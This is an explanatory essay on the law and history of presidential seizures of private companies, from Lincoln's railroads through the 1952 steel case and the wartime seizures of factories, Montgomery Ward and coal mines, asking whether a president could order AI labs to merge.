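# Presidential seizure of private companies, the 1952 steel case, and whether a president could force AI labs to merge

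## What a presidential seizure is and where the power can come from

In a presidential seizure, the government takes control of a private business on the order of the president of the United States. Presidents have ordered seizures since the Civil War, mostly in wartime and often to stop a strike. The question today is whether a president could go further and order competing AI companies to merge, using only existing law. The main precedent is the steel case, *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court (1952) ruled that President Harry Truman could not take over the country's steel mills on his own authority.

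### Seizure, merger and the terms in between

In a seizure, the government takes possession or control of a business, usually temporarily and usually without changing who owns it. In December 1944, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt directed the secretary of war to take over and run facilities of the retailer Montgomery Ward, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois recounted in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945), but the shareholders still owned the company.

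In a condemnation, the government permanently acquires property for a public use and pays the owner. The secretary of transportation can condemn land for an interstate highway, but only after the state has asked for this and agreed to pay part of the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023). Judges use the word more loosely. In the steel case, Justice William Douglas called even a seizure of a week or a month a condemnation that the government must pay for.

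Nationalization makes the government the owner of a company or a whole industry. Justice Douglas wrote that permanently taking the steel mills would amount to nationalizing the industry.

Under regulation, by contrast, owners keep and run their property but must follow rules, such as a federal minimum wage. The line between regulating property and taking it is not always clear. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a state had taken property from farm employers by requiring them to let union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year.

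A forced merger is a government order that separate companies combine their assets, staff and management under one control. For example, a president might order OpenAI and Anthropic to put their researchers, data centers and model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model) under a single board. The companies could remain entirely privately owned, and the government would not have to run them. Seizing many companies at once does not merge them. Truman's order covered most of the steel industry, but each company's managers were to keep collecting and spending money in that company's name. A president can also end a seizure by returning the business, but after a merger there may be no separate business left to return.

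### A statute or the Constitution

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court in the steel case, began from the premise that Truman's power to seize the steel mills had to come "either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". An emergency may be a reason to use a power, but only one that Congress or the Constitution has already granted.

Congress can grant powers in advance through statutes that go unused until a war begins or a president proclaims an emergency. In 1939 the attorney general, at Congress's request, listed ninety-nine such statutes. Roosevelt's government relied on a wartime labor statute when it took over Montgomery Ward. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put defense orders ahead of other business, is still in force. A president can rely on a statute only if he or she meets its conditions.

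Congress can also approve a president's action afterwards. President Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge review the detention, and Congress ratified the suspension in 1863. On rare occasions courts have even treated Congress's failure to object as approval, as Richards notes in *Executive Orders* (2021), an introduction to the subject for members of Congress.

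Without a statute, a president has to claim inherent power, meaning power drawn directly from the Constitution. No clause mentions taking over a business, so government lawyers rely on broader language in Article II, which covers the presidency. In its 1952 brief, reproduced on the website Lone Dissent, the government listed Truman's roles as chief executive and commander in chief, his responsibility for foreign affairs and his duty to execute the laws. It argued that he had acted on "the sum of his powers".

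Three clauses carry most of the weight, and lawyers dispute the reach of each.

- "The executive Power shall be vested in a President." In 1952 the government took these words as a grant of every executive power that a government can have. On the narrower reading they only assign to the president the powers that the rest of Article II goes on to list. Justice Robert Jackson took the narrower view in the steel case. If the opening words already covered everything, he reasoned, the framers had no cause to add small items such as the right to ask department heads for written opinions.
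- The president is "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy". The argument for seizure is that American troops were fighting in Korea, that their weapons needed steel, and that the person who commands them must be able to keep the steel coming. The trouble is where this would stop, since a modern army depends on a large part of the economy. Black accepted that judges had upheld broad powers for commanders in a theater of war, but he would not stretch those cases to labor disputes at home.
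- The president "shall take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". A president can argue that Congress has already ordered something, a weapons program for example, and that a shutdown would wreck it. The reply is that a duty to carry out laws reaches only as far as the laws do.

Congress's powers, listed in Article I, are more specific. Congress regulates commerce among the states and with other countries. It raises taxes and decides how to spend them. It raises and supports armies, maintains a navy and makes rules for both. It may also pass any law "necessary and proper" for carrying out its own powers or those of any other part of the federal government, including the presidency.

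That list covers almost everything a seizure involves, including the company's business, the army's supplies and the money to pay the owners. It would also cover a forced merger of companies that sell across state lines. Black thought it "beyond question" that Congress could have adopted the policies in Truman's order. So the argument in these cases is usually about whether the president may take over a company alone, and seldom about whether the federal government as a whole may do so.

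### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Just compensation normally means the market value of what the owner lost. The government owes compensation for temporary possession as well as for a permanent taking.

Courts have defined "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), five of the nine justices let a city take privately owned land and transfer it to another private party as part of a plan to revive the local economy. They warned that a transfer between private owners outside such a plan would raise the suspicion of a private purpose. That warning is relevant to a forced merger, which would move assets between private companies. Courts in these cases have also deferred mostly to legislatures. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in 1946 the Court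 said it was Congress's function to decide what type of taking is for a public use. A president acting without Congress would therefore have a weaker claim to deference.

The Constitution requires a president who seizes private property to have the authority to take it, as well as to pay a fair price. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, which assumes that it already has the power to take it. The Supreme Court has long inferred from the amendment that the federal government has this power, but officials generally exercise it under a statute that specifies who may take what, and how.

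Douglas tied the two requirements together in his steel opinion. The president cannot raise revenue, he wrote, so a president who seizes a steel mill is committing money that only Congress can supply. Douglas concluded that only the branch with the power to pay can authorize a seizure or ratify one that has already happened. He was writing for himself, and the Court's opinion does not rest on this argument. The argument still leaves presidents some room, because Congress can ratify and pay for a seizure afterward. Douglas also acknowledged cases in which officials did something Congress had authorized and, as a side effect, took property that the government then had to pay for, even though Congress may not have had a taking in mind.

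An owner whose factory is seized by an officer without authority might have no claim to compensation. In *United States v. North American Co.* (1920), the Supreme Court said that the government is liable for a taking only if Congress, or an official empowered by Congress, authorized the officer who took the property. In 1952 the government argued that the steel companies could wait and sue for full compensation if the seizure turned out to be unlawful. The Court answered that earlier cases cast doubt on that right, and that the damage to a going business would in any case be hard or impossible to measure.

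An owner with a good claim for compensation may still not get the business back. Owners who want money from the federal government usually go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award payment but generally cannot order officials to end a seizure. A company that wants the seizure stopped needs an injunction from a federal district court.

### Orders, injunctions and stays

A president would normally begin a seizure with an executive order, a written directive usually addressed to officials. It looks like a law and can have the force of one, but it needs only the president's signature, and the next president can generally revoke it with another order. A law has to pass both houses of Congress and then get the president's signature or, after a veto, a two-thirds vote in each house, as the law professor Alison LaCroix explained in UChicago News' *Trump's executive orders* (2025).

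Richards stresses that an executive order has legal effect only if it rests on Article II or on power delegated by Congress. By custom, the Justice Department reviews a draft for legality before the president signs it, but presidents face no penalty for skipping this review, and some have skipped it for important orders. A signed order is therefore no evidence that the president had the power to issue it, and someone has to challenge it in court to test whether he did.

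A company that wants a court to block a seizure usually asks for an injunction, a court order that requires a person or an institution to do something or to stop doing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* distinguishes injunctions by stage. A temporary restraining order prevents immediate harm for a short time. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are while the case goes on, and a permanent one follows a final decision. The Supreme Court decided the constitutional question in the steel case even though the case never got past the preliminary stage.

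A stay halts or postpones a court proceeding, or makes an order unenforceable for a time, as the Supreme Court explained in *Nken v. Holder* (2009, reproduced on FindLaw). It acts on the court's order, not on the parties. If a trial judge forbids a seizure and the government appeals, a higher court can stay the injunction, and the government keeps control until the appeal is over. In 1952, the court of appeals stayed the steel injunction on the day the trial judge issued it. A company can therefore win in the first court and still spend weeks or months under government control.

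Since June 2025, a company also has more reason to bring its own lawsuit. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions, which block a policy for everyone, not only for the people who sued (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration*, 2025). The change should make little difference if a president ordered two labs to merge, because an injunction protecting only one of them would still stop the merger.

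### Why companies sue the cabinet officer

A company that objects to a president's order does not usually sue the president. The reason dates to *State of Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), in which the state asked the Supreme Court to stop President Andrew Johnson from enforcing the Reconstruction Acts, the laws that put most of the defeated South under military rule. The Court refused even to let the state file the suit. Chief Justice Salmon Chase reasoned that if the president ignored an injunction, the Court could not enforce it. If the president obeyed and stopped carrying out an act of Congress, the House might impeach him for it, and the Court could hardly step in to protect him.

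Scholars have criticized the decision ever since. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, set out the main objections when President Donald Trump's lawyers relied on the case in a dispute over his Twitter account. One is that Chase treated the matter as one of presidential discretion, but no president has discretion to violate the Constitution. Another is that courts have since given orders to presidents, including in 1974, when the Supreme Court upheld a subpoena to President Richard Nixon for the Watergate tapes. On this view, a court could enjoin a president if no subordinate were available to sue.

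In practice, there is nearly always an official to sue, because presidents act through other people, and a court can forbid those people to carry out an unlawful order. Justia's *Presidential Immunity from Judicial Direction* calls this a form of legal fiction, since the decision being challenged is really the president's. The steel companies sued Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, whom Truman had told to take possession of the mills, and the case bears Sawyer's name. A president could address a merger order to the AI labs directly, but some official would still have to enforce it against a lab that refused, and the lab could sue that official.

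## Seizures from the Civil War to the return of the railroads in 1920

### Lincoln and the lines into Washington

Abraham Lincoln took over railroads nine months before Congress passed a law authorizing it. In April 1861, after Fort Sumter fell and Lincoln called for 75,000 troops, a crowd in Baltimore attacked Massachusetts soldiers on their way to Washington. Local militias then began destroying railroad lines, according to Crossroads of War (2024), a website on the Civil War in Maryland. Northern troops could no longer count on reaching the capital, and Lincoln ordered the seizure of the rail and telegraph lines that led there.

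On January 31, 1862, Congress authorized the president to take any or all of the country's railroad and telegraph lines when he judged that public safety required it, and to put their employees under military control. The army's Adjutant General's Office sent the act to the troops as *General Orders, No. 10*. In areas of rebellion, anyone who resisted risked a court-martial and the death penalty. Three Senate-confirmed commissioners would assess what the government owed each company and submit the award to Congress. The power to run the lines would end once it was no longer needed to suppress the rebellion.

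Lincoln soon used the act. In an *Executive Order* of February 25, 1862, he took military possession of every telegraph line and forbade unauthorized messages about military operations. In May he took all the railroads. The Burlington Weekly Hawk-Eye, an Iowa newspaper, printed that order under the heading *Seizure of Railroads*. The order left the companies' officers and workers in place but required them to stand ready to carry troops and munitions ahead of all other business.

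Ninety years later, both sides in the Supreme Court's steel case cited this history. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who would have upheld Truman's seizure, noted that the sponsors of the 1862 act had said they were only confirming a power Lincoln already had. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who voted against Truman, stressed that Lincoln had acted where fighting had already cut off troops from the capital, and that Congress had ratified his order. The act's wording fits Frankfurter's side better. Congress wrote that the president "is hereby authorized", which is how it grants a power, and it made the power temporary. It could not have put an end date on a power that Lincoln held directly from the Constitution. But Lincoln held the lines for months without a statute, and the act contains no criticism of him for doing so.

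### Officers who took property in war

Nineteenth-century courts mostly dealt with seizures by soldiers in the field. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), a Mexican War case, an army officer named David Mitchell had forced the trader Manuel Harmony to bring his wagons, mules and goods on an expedition into Mexico, and Harmony lost them. Harmony sued Mitchell personally and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that an officer may take private property in war only if the danger is immediate or the need is too urgent to wait for the civil authorities. His commander's order did not protect Mitchell from liability.

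*United States v. Russell* (1872) concerned three river steamers that army quartermasters had taken during the Civil War, citing "imperative military necessity". The Court applied the same test but found that the emergency was real this time, so the officers were not trespassers and the government had to pay the owner in full.

The two cases give narrow support to a president who acts before Congress can. Both involved movable property that soldiers wanted for immediate use, and in both the owner sought money afterward. Neither court had to decide whether a president could take control of an industry and keep it.

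### Wilson takes the railroads

Congress authorized the seizure of railroads before the United States entered the First World War. A clause in the Army Appropriations Act of August 29, 1916 let the president, in time of war, take control of "any system or systems of transportation" through the secretary of war and use them for troops, war material, or other purposes connected with the emergency.

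The railroads first tried to coordinate voluntarily, through a committee of their executives. Running the lines as one system meant diverting traffic from some companies to others, and the committee had no power to compensate the companies that lost business. President Woodrow Wilson said that several railroads had already lost money by following its orders. According to *Transportation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, there was also serious doubt about whether the companies were breaking the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, by cooperating. Workers were threatening to strike for higher pay, and freight was piling up. When the government took over, the eastern lines held about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal.

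Wilson issued his proclamation on December 26, 1917, and the government took possession at noon two days later. The United States Railroad Administration, which ran the lines, reprinted the text in its *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919). Wilson cited the 1916 clause, Congress's declarations of war, and any other powers he might have. He made William McAdoo, his treasury secretary and son-in-law, director general of the railroads.

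According to McAdoo's *Report to the President* (1918), 2,905 companies owned or controlled the country's 397,014 miles of track and employed about 1.7 million people. Only 185 of the companies ran major systems.

### Running rival lines as one system

At first, the companies' own boards and officers kept running the trains under McAdoo's orders. He then built a separate chain of command, dividing the country into seven regions, each under an experienced railroad executive, with federal managers below them running the individual lines. These managers had to resign as officers and directors of their old companies. Financial History (2024) explains that they were to set aside their company loyalties and work only for the national system. Company presidents who did not join the government looked after their shareholders and creditors and had no say over operations.

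With the government running the railroads, they no longer had reason to compete for customers. McAdoo told them to stop soliciting business, merged their city ticket offices and cut most of their advertising, saving an estimated $23.6 million. A ticket between two cities became valid on any line that connected them. New York passengers on the Baltimore & Ohio's trains from Washington had previously finished the trip by ferry. Those trains now ran into the Pennsylvania Railroad's Manhattan station, and the two rivals staggered their departures. McAdoo also cut duplicate passenger trains that had covered about 47 million miles a year in the West and the Eastern region.

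Freight managers looked for the shortest practical route, whoever owned the track. One new route from Los Angeles to Dallas and Fort Worth was more than 500 miles shorter than one shippers had often used. In one western area, managers rerouted 8,999 cars in about 60 days and saved 195 miles on each. The railroads also stopped charging one another daily rent for cars and billed only the actual cost of using them.

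Central control also changed what the railroads bought and built. They had reportedly owned 2,023 styles of freight car, and the administration settled on about 12 standard types for new orders. It bought supplies through regional committees, so the lines no longer bid against each other. When McAdoo asked for construction and equipment budgets, he warned that some projects that made sense for a single company might be unnecessary now that the company could use a competitor's facilities. The railroads asked for $1.33 billion, which his staff initially cut to $975 million.

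The railroads still had separate owners, but McAdoo went further with the companies that shipped parcels by train. The four largest, Adams, American, Wells Fargo and Southern, combined into a single American Railway Express Company, which paid the Railroad Administration 50.25% of its gross parcel revenue. This was a true merger, though it rested on a negotiated contract. McAdoo said it would last only as long as federal control, but the company continued after the government returned the railroads to their owners.

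McAdoo's figures for most of the large railroads show that more freight was moving by the spring of 1918:

| Measure | April 1917 | April 1918 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid freight, in billions of ton-miles | 31.5 | 34.3 | +8.9% |
| Freight cars in service, in millions | 2.27 | 2.39 | +5.1% |
| Tons per train | 651 | 696 | +6.9% |
| Tons per loaded car | 25.7 | 29.4 | +14.4% |

Freight, measured in ton-miles (one ton carried one mile), grew faster than the number of cars, which suggests that the railroads were using their equipment better. McAdoo reported that the backlog on the eastern lines was gone by September. But he was assessing his own management, and better weather after an unusually severe winter also helped. He admitted that it was too early to measure the effect of many of the changes.

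At least one of his claims was overstated. He wrote that federal control had cut the number of highly paid railroad officials by 400. His own table lists another 136 officials in Washington and the regional offices, which brings the reduction to 264.

### What the owners received

Wilson took the railroads before Congress had settled how to pay for them, which it did in the Federal Control Act of March 21, 1918. Under the act, the government could guarantee each railroad a yearly payment of up to its average annual operating income over the three years ending June 30, 1917. The government kept any income from the line above the guaranteed payment and covered any shortfall.

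The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, calculated the average from their accounts. A company that did not accept the offer could still get up to 90% of the estimated amount while it argued for more. Its claim went to a board of three referees and then, if necessary, to the Court of Claims. The president could also agree to a different amount if a railroad's recent past was so unusual that the formula would be plainly unfair, for instance because its line was still undeveloped. That exception would matter a lot for a young company with large losses and fast growth, since its past earnings would be a poor measure of its value.

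Congress put $500 million into a fund for running the system and paying the owners. The government had to return each railroad in roughly the same condition as when it took over. It could order improvements and charge the company for them.

The government did not take ownership of the railroads, although the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* calls the seizure nationalization. The companies kept their shareholders and debts, and they could continue paying their regular dividends. The Lehigh Valley Railroad, for example, published its own annual report for 1919, which listed about $11.3 million due from the government for the year.

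This makes the railroad takeover the closest early case of a president combining rival companies by order. The 1916 clause did not mention combining them, but it let Wilson take control of many systems at once and have a single manager run them together. Congress accepted the result in 1918, when it told the Interstate Commerce Commission to consider, in judging rates, that the railroads were under "unified and coordinated national control and not in competition". Wilson had one statute that authorized the takeover and, within three months of it, another that paid for it and recognized the combination. Neither statute let him merge the railroads' ownership.

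### The other seizures of 1918

In July 1918, Congress passed a joint resolution that let the president take over telephone, telegraph, cable and radio systems during the war. Wilson put the telephone and telegraph companies under the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, who ran them for a year. South Dakota fought the takeover because it wanted to keep setting local telephone rates, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1919.

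The government also took individual factories. The National Defense Act of 1916 let the president place compulsory orders for war supplies and seize the plant of an owner who refused to fill them. Current law includes a similar power. In September 1918, the War Department took over the revolver maker Smith & Wesson after the company rejected a ruling by the National War Labor Board, which Wilson had created to settle labor disputes. The 1916 act dealt with refusals to fill orders for goods, so it was a doubtful basis for enforcing a labor ruling, and lawyers later disputed whether it applied.

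Frankfurter counted eleven seizures of industrial facilities under Wilson. He wrote that in each, Wilson had acted, "or at least purported to act", under authority from Congress. Frankfurter therefore did not think these seizures showed what a president could do without a statute.

### The return and the bill

The Federal Control Act allowed the government to keep the railroads for up to 21 months after the peace treaty took effect. In December 1918, a month after the fighting stopped, McAdoo told Congress that this would not work. He argued that managers and workers could not concentrate on their jobs if they knew that their old companies would soon be back in charge. He wanted either a five-year extension or a prompt return.

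Congress did not grant the extension. The Transportation Act of 1920 ended federal control at 12:01 a.m. on March 1, 1920, after 26 months.

Federal control had been expensive. McAdoo had raised wages, by up to 43% for the lowest-paid workers, and raised freight rates by an average of 25% to help cover the cost. A later director general, James Davis, told President Calvin Coolidge that expenses had still exceeded receipts by an estimated $1.12 billion over the whole period, Time magazine reported. That is about $43 million a month. The government spent another $536 million guaranteeing the railroads' earnings for their first six months back in private hands.

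The companies also claimed $768 million in damages, saying the government had not properly maintained their property. Walker Hines, McAdoo's successor, denied this and said the government had substantially kept up the equipment. The Railroad Administration was still settling accounts long after the railroads were returned to their owners, and closed only in 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

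The 1920 act that ended Wilson's takeover of the railroads expressly preserved the 1916 clause that had authorized it, so a president could take the railroads again in the next war.

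## Seizures of factories, mines and shops, 1941 to 1951

In June 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt seized an aircraft factory where a strike had stopped work. He could not use the 1916 railroad clause, because it covered only transportation in wartime and the United States was still at peace. Over the next five years, he and Truman seized factories, coal mines, oil refineries and a retail chain, mostly under statutes that Congress passed for the purpose.

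### The aircraft strike of June 1941

North American Aviation built military aircraft at Inglewood, near Los Angeles. In March 1941 the United Auto Workers won the right to represent the plant's workers, beating a rival union by 70 votes, according to the LA Daily Mirror's *North American Aviation Strike* (2011). The contract talks went to the National Defense Mediation Board, which Roosevelt had also created that March. The board could recommend terms but not impose them. The workers went on strike on June 5, before the board had finished.

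Four days later, in *Executive Order 8773*, Roosevelt (1941) directed Secretary of War Henry Stimson to take possession of the plant and operate it. He wrote that the company had contracts to build military aircraft and that the government already owned unfinished planes, raw material and machinery inside the plant. He also accused the strikers of breaking an agreement their representatives had made. For authority, he cited "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his positions as president and commander in chief, but he did not name a statute.

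The Army sent 3,500 troops, according to Papers Past's *American Plane Factory Strike*, a news report in a New Zealand newspaper archive. Motorized units patrolled the areas where returning workers lived, and 8,000 strikers received telegrams promising protection if they came back. At first only 900 of the 6,000 night-shift workers returned. But the strike was over by June 10, and Stimson released a telegram from the commander at the plant that read "Strike broken wide open," according to Papers Past's *Army Takes Over Plant*. The national leaders of the auto workers and of their federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), had sided with the Army against the local strikers, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2025).

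Roosevelt returned the plant on July 2, after the company and the union agreed on a raise and "maintenance of membership", a rule that union members must stay in the union while the contract lasts. Disputes over the same rule led to many later seizures.

### Jackson's defense of the seizure

Attorney General Robert Jackson, who joined the Supreme Court a month later, publicly defended the seizure. He said the situation was closer to an insurrection than a strike, and that the strikes were following Communist Party lines, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Strike Broken* (1941).

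Jackson also made a legal argument, which Chief Justice Vinson quoted at length in the Supreme Court's steel case. Congress had passed laws telling the president to equip a larger army, strengthen the navy and send supplies to allies under the Lend-Lease Act. Jackson argued that the president had a constitutional duty to carry out those laws and wide discretion over how to do it. He added that the president, as commander in chief, should not let the armed forces "become paralyzed" for lack of supplies that Congress had paid for. Jackson concluded that the order rested on the "aggregate" of the president's powers under the Constitution and the statutes.

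None of the laws Jackson listed directed the president to seize a factory. Jackson treated them as instructions to get a result and left the method to the president. This reasoning would let a president seize almost any business whose products Congress had given him money to buy. The facts at Inglewood were much narrower, because the government was the plant's customer and owned much of what was inside. Jackson relied on such differences in 1952, when he denied that the 1941 seizure was a precedent for Truman's.

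One statute came close. Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of September 1940, the peacetime draft law, let the president take immediate possession of a plant that could make military supplies if its owner refused to fill a government order or to put it ahead of other work. The government had to pay "fair and just" compensation. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman 1959), the Army's official history, names this act as the legal authority for the 1941 seizures. That is hard to reconcile with the act's wording, because North American had not refused anything and had stopped delivering planes because its workers were on strike.

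In 1941, Senator Tom Connally of Texas proposed closing the gap by letting the president seize a plant whenever an interruption of production would unduly impede the defense effort. His supporters did not suggest that Roosevelt lacked this power, and some opponents called the amendment unnecessary because they thought he already had it. Congress did not approve it that year.

### Two more plants before Pearl Harbor

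Roosevelt took two more strikebound plants before the United States entered the war, again without naming a statute. In August 1941 he seized the Federal Shipbuilding yard at Kearny, New Jersey, and the government held it until January. In October he seized Air Associates, a small company in Bendix, New Jersey, that made and sold aircraft parts.

At Air Associates, management would not settle. The company challenged the auto workers' election victory and refused to cooperate with the mediation board, and disorders broke out at the plant. The Army Air Forces had threatened to cancel the company's contracts but decided they could not quickly get the parts elsewhere. On October 30 the War Department recommended seizure. Roosevelt signed the order within hours, and an Air Forces colonel, Roy Jones, took possession the next morning.

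The Army did much more than restart production. It arranged advance payments on the company's contracts and better terms from its banks, because the company could barely afford the raise the union wanted. It also pressed the directors to replace the managers, and they reluctantly did. The company's new president signed a union contract on December 26, and the Army left three days later. Within three months the company was behind on its deliveries again. Fairchild and Grossman report that it recovered only after the old managers regained control in April 1942.

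### The War Labor Disputes Act

Once the country was at war, Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board to settle disputes without strikes. The board issued orders but could not enforce them itself. When a company or a union defied an order, the board referred the case to the president, who could seize the business.

In May 1943 Roosevelt seized the nation's coal mines during a strike, still without citing a statute. Connally's seizure bill was then back before the Senate, and he said its purpose was to show the country that Congress was "squarely behind the President". Senator Millard Tydings proposed an amendment to expressly validate the coal seizure. The bill's sponsors objected that this would cast doubt on whether the seizure was already legal, and the amendment failed.

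Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, also called the Smith-Connally Act, on June 25, 1943, over Roosevelt's veto. Before the president could use it to seize a plant, he had to find and proclaim three things:

- a labor disturbance had interrupted the plant's operation;
- the interruption would unduly impede the war effort;
- a seizure was necessary to keep the plant running.

The power covered any "plant, mine, or facility" equipped to make or mine anything that might be needed or useful for the war effort. The government had to keep the wages and working conditions in force when it took over, unless the War Labor Board approved a change. It had to return the plant within 60 days after production had recovered. The act also made it a crime to encourage a strike at a seized plant.

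Congress broadened section 9 of the draft law at the same time to cover mines and other facilities as well as factories. The new seizure power lapsed on December 31, 1946, although the government could keep plants it already held for another six months. Section 9 expired in March 1947.

Vinson later interpreted this history, like that of the 1862 railroad act, as Congress recognizing a power the president already had. The sponsors' speeches support this interpretation, but the later act's conditions and end date count against it, as does the end date in the 1862 act.

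### How many seizures, and how many without a statute

John Blackman's study, published by Harvard University Press, lists 71 presidential seizures in labor disputes. One appendix covers 49 in which the government was enforcing a contested ruling, so breaking strikes was only part of the purpose.

The table Justice Frankfurter attached to his opinion in the Supreme Court's steel case is the fullest source on the legal basis of each seizure. It has 70 entries from 1941 to 1950, and in 13 of them the president cited no specific statute. Some entries cover a single factory and others a whole industry. Eight entries did not involve a labor dispute.

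| When the seizure began | Seizures | No specific statute cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1941, before Pearl Harbor | 4 | 3 |
| From Pearl Harbor to the 1943 act | 8 | 8 |
| From the 1943 act to Japan's surrender | 46 | 2 |
| From the surrender to the end of 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 to 1950 | 3 | 0 |

A president may have statutory authority for a seizure even if he cites none. Two of the 13 seizures were of railroads in wartime, which the 1916 clause allowed. Another two came after the 1943 act, and the government could at least argue that the act covered them. That leaves nine, which matches Frankfurter's count. Six of the nine came after Congress had declared war. The other three, North American, Federal Shipbuilding and Air Associates, are the only seizures of the period that a president made in peacetime without clear authority from Congress. All three began within five months of each other.

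From 1947 to 1950, Truman seized only railroads, and he used the 1916 clause each time. He took most of the country's lines in August 1950, during the Korean War, and kept them until May 1952.

Owners and unions rarely went to court to argue that a seizure was illegal. Frankfurter marked only six entries in which someone had done so. Most of the litigation was about the consequences of a seizure, such as who had to pay for what.

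### Running a seized plant

The president usually assigned a seized plant to the department that bought its products, most often the War or Navy Department. An officer arrived with the order, posted notices that the government was in possession, and asked the managers to stay on and run the plant for the United States. Most agreed. The government kept separate accounts for the period so that it and the company could settle up afterward. Little changed day to day for the workers, but the officer in charge could overrule the company and carry out a labor ruling that its owners had rejected.

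The Army tried to stay out of the bargaining. It wanted both sides to see it as neutral, and it thought the people who would have to live with the contract after the soldiers left should negotiate it themselves.

This arrangement depended on the owner's cooperation, and the S. A. Woods Machine Company of Boston did not cooperate. Woods made artillery shells in one plant and woodworking machinery in another. In August 1942 it refused a War Labor Board order that included maintenance of membership. The workers were not on strike, and the shell plant was in full production when the Army took it. The company's two top officers held a controlling interest, so the Army could not persuade shareholders to replace them. Army lawyers also doubted that the government could enforce union membership on people now on a federal payroll, or use federal money for a retroactive raise.

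The Army solved both problems by hiring another private company to run the plants. The Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, operated them for the rest of the war and signed the union contract that Woods had refused. The Army soon had cheaper sources of shells, but it kept ordering from the Woods plant, partly because Murray did not want to run the machinery business without the profitable shell contracts. Officials also feared that closing the plants would undermine the government's labor policy, and the Army stayed for three years.

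By late 1943 Roosevelt was using seizures to enforce labor rulings in businesses that hardly mattered to the war. One seizure involved a group of tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, that processed leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. Two unions were competing for the workers there, and one had ignored a War Labor Board order to end a strike. An official in the Army's labor branch wrote that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". The seizure was meant to show that nobody could defy the board. Fairchild and Grossman base these stories largely on the research of John Ohly, whose own account was later published as *Industrialists in olive drab* (1999).

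When the problem was bad management, the government sometimes changed who controlled the company. In April 1942 the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, which was behind on its aircraft deliveries. The Navy left a month later, after the company had a new board and new officers. The majority shareholders had also put their votes in a trust for two and a half years to support the new president. At York Safe and Lock in Pennsylvania, the Navy's representatives ran most of the business, but the government condemned one part and transferred it to another manufacturer, Blaw-Knox.

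Of these seizures, York came closest to a forced merger, and even there the permanent transfer required a separate condemnation. Even when Truman seized half of the country's oil refining capacity in October 1945, his aim was to settle a wage dispute. He returned the plants once the owners agreed to an 18 percent raise.

Most seizures ended this way, with a settlement. Some were very short, such as that of the Cleveland electric company, which the government held for two days in January 1945. But it kept the Toledo, Peoria and Western Railroad for more than three years.

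### Montgomery Ward

The most disputed wartime seizure was that of the retailer Montgomery Ward. The company had about 600 stores, 78,000 employees and 30 million mail-order customers, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and Roosevelt. In 1942 he accepted a union contract at his Chicago warehouse only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to. When the contract expired, he refused to renew it, and in April 1944 the workers went on strike.

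Avery's lawyers argued that the 1943 act did not apply to Montgomery Ward. The act covered places equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining", and a store mostly sells what other people have made. Attorney General Francis Biddle told Roosevelt that he could seize the company anyway. Biddle pointed out that it supplied much of what American farmers bought, and that one of its divisions made aircraft parts. The company had also described itself as essential to the war effort when requesting priority access to scarce materials, and the government had granted tens of thousands of those requests.

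Biddle added a second argument that did not depend on the act. In wartime, he wrote, the president's combined constitutional powers let him take reasonable steps to prevent labor disturbances that seriously threatened the conduct of the war. On this view, the power extended to ordinary shops, because a modern war needs an orderly civilian economy. This went further than Jackson's 1941 argument, which concerned a plant that made weapons for the government.

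Roosevelt signed the first order on April 25, 1944, again citing no statute. Stimson did not want his soldiers selling women's underwear, so the Commerce Department took charge. Avery refused to leave his office, and on April 27 Biddle had two soldiers carry him out. Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of the removal on their front pages. In a Gallup poll, about 60 percent of Americans called the seizure a mistake. The government returned the property on May 9. The seizure had achieved little by then, because Avery could still run most of the company by telephone.

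He kept defying the War Labor Board, and in December 1944 workers struck again, this time in Detroit. Roosevelt seized the company's facilities in nine cities, including Chicago. He sent the Army this time, over its objections, and cited both the 1943 act and section 9.

The government also sued Montgomery Ward, asking a federal court in Chicago to declare the seizure lawful and to stop the company from interfering. The district judge ruled against the government, finding that the act did not cover a retailer and that the president had no constitutional power to seize one without the act's authority. The Army stayed in possession while the government appealed.

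In June 1945 a divided appeals court reversed the decision. The majority held that "production" included storing goods and moving them to the people who used them, as Montgomery Ward did. That was enough to decide the case under the statute. The majority also made some favorable remarks about emergency powers but did not need them to reach its result.

Montgomery Ward asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government returned the property at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, the night before it filed its reply. In November the Court took the case, threw out the appeals court's judgment and ordered the suit dismissed as moot because the seizure had ended. The case therefore left no binding precedent on either question. The district judge had rejected Biddle's constitutional argument, and no higher court had ruled on it.

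### The coal mines and the union's fines

Roosevelt and Truman seized coal mines every year from 1943 to 1946. Seizing the mines did not always end the strikes. During the first seizure, which lasted from May to October 1943, the miners went on strike again in June. The secretary of the interior, who was in charge of the mines, raised the miners' take-home pay by putting them on a six-day week of eight-hour days.

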